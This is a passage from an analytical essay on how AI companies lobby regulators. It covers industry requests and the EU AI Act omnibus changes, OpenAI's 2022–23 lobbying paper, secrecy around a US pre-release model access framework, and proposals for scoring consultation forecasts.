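The EU's digital omnibus offers more to compare, because the companies' requests, the Commission's proposal and the final changes to the AI Act are all public. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, set passages from the proposal beside passages from industry papers. They concluded that the Commission had adopted the industry's main messages, and reported that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

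*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi and several allies, describes what happened to the AI proposals in the final negotiations. The table combines the two analyses.

| What industry asked for | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Agreed text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE: abolish registration of AI systems and the databases | End registration for systems that companies judge exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration stays, with less information in the public entry |
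| CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE: delay duties until at least 12 months after standards are available | Start six or 12 months after standards and other support are ready, with final dates | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Meta: pause the whole AI Act | Delay mainly the high-risk duties | The same, with fixed dates |
| Google: let developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extend this permission beyond high-risk systems | Extended, with conditions such as deleting the data |

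The industry got at least part of what it wanted in every row of the table, but the agreed text matches its requests less closely than the proposal does. A list of such matches can mislead, because a match is not always a sign of capture. Digital rights groups asked lawmakers to keep registration, and lawmakers did. A comparison of texts would count that as the same kind of match, though few people would call it capture.

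Some of the other matches are loose. Google asked the German government to support a rule letting companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would help Google, but the grounds for refusal differ, and the German government had lobbied for the Commission's version. On automated decisions, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves concluded that insurers, not technology companies, had been the decisive lobby.

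The Commission gave other explanations for the omnibus. It justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards, which were in fact late. It said its narrower definition of personal data followed a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The late standards and the judgment are plausible reasons why the Commission might have proposed something similar without any lobbying. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also said that users' fundamental rights would remain fully protected, but the Commission had not tested that conclusion in an impact assessment.

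The campaigners only partly meet Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. They have good evidence that the industry acted deliberately and that the proposal moved in its direction, but they mostly assume that the existing rules served the public interest, and they show little about what caused the changes. The spending figures don't help establish the cause, because they cover lobbying on every EU digital law and measure effort rather than success. A count of all the industry's requests, including those the Commission refused, would be more useful. If the Commission had granted 30 of 40 industry requests but only two of 40 equally well-evidenced requests from campaign groups, late standards and a court judgment could not easily explain the difference.

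EDRi, like the organisations that complained to the Ombudsman, objects to the Commission's reliance on "reality checks" with industry. It adds that the Commission made little use of the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

Outsiders can learn much more from documents that a company did not expect to become public, as OpenAI's work on the original AI Act shows. In June 2023 Time magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. OpenAI had met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent officials a seven-page paper on the draft law that September. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have treated some AI-generated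 text and images as high-risk.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and it left out the amendment. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, as is the fact that its requests were specific. But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so the result might have been the same if OpenAI had sent nothing. Parliament also added duties for developers of such models, which OpenAI's paper had not asked for. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that the draft had changed a lot since September 2022.

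OpenAI's argument was also partly right, because the risk from a language model depends heavily on how it is used. Critics could have answered that the developer is often the only company able to fix a fault in the model, so duties on its customers would not be enough. But the public first saw the paper six days after Parliament voted.

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written record. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts indicate what the experts worry about but don't measure how often each method works. If agenda-setting matters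 as much as these experts think, an outsider who studies only comments and drafts will miss much of the industry's influence.

### When the government withholds the records

Secrecy can stop all of these checks from working. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

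Suppose the framework applies only to models above a certain size. Officials might have chosen that size because tests showed that smaller models were harmless, or because a large developer suggested a threshold just above the size of its next model. Without the drafts, the reasons and a list of the companies consulted, outsiders cannot tell which happened. Officials who had weighed the evidence carefully couldn't prove it either, and rivals would have good reason to suspect that the developer had set the threshold.

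Governments have good reasons to hide some details, such as the questions they use to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. They could still publish the criteria for choosing models, the names of the organisations they consulted and a summary of the disputed points. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general, who investigates an agency from the inside, could read the rest in private.

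### Scoring forecasts after a rule takes effect

Respondents make many predictions in consultations, and some of them can eventually be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | What an official could count | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: registering an exempted AI system costs a company about €100 | Staff hours at a sample of companies | Yes, once companies have to register |
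| California's privacy agency: its rules on automated decisions will cost $143 million in the first year | Spending at a sample of businesses | Yes, from 2028 |
| Europe Economics: AI investment in the UK will be $4.0–5.3 billion in 2025 without a copyright exception | Investment in 2025 | Only if everyone agrees which investment counts |
| Center for Data Innovation: the AI Act will cost €31 billion by 2025 | Nothing, because the main duties had not started | No |
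| Chamber of Progress: California's SB 53 will discourage entrepreneurs | New AI companies in California and other states | No, because the forecast has no number or date |

Cost forecasts are the easiest to score. An official divides the forecast by the actual cost, so a trade body that predicted £40 million for a rule that cost £20 million scores 2. If it scores about 2 on several rules, she has a good reason to halve its next estimate. Using each body's own record is fairer than applying the same discount to everyone. If the trade body responded by doubling its forecasts again, its score would soon rise to 4.

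Governments already review many rules, mainly to check whether they worked and whether the government's own estimates were right. British departments normally carry out a post-implementation review within about five years, and the Regulatory Policy Committee examines the larger ones. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029. American agencies must review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. The body responsible for a rule usually does the review, so it has an interest in a good result. None of these procedures requires reviewers to score respondents' forecasts, and none of the three governments appears to keep a public record of how accurate past respondents were.

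A record of forecasts would take little work to start. When a consultation closes, officials could list the ten most important forecasts, with who made each one, what conditions it depends on and when to check it. A scrutiny body could hold the list, since the department that wrote the rule may prefer not to revisit it. If ministers later changed the rule, the body would mark forecasts about the old version as untested rather than wrong.

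The record would need some protection against gaming. A company that predicted a six-month delay could hold back its product for six months to protect its score, so forecasts about a respondent's own conduct should count for less than forecasts about things it doesn't control. A trade body with a bad record could also set up a new coalition with no record. Officials could prevent this by attaching scores to whoever paid for the forecast. A small charity or start-up answering for the first time would have no score, and officials should judge its evidence on the methods and data it sends.
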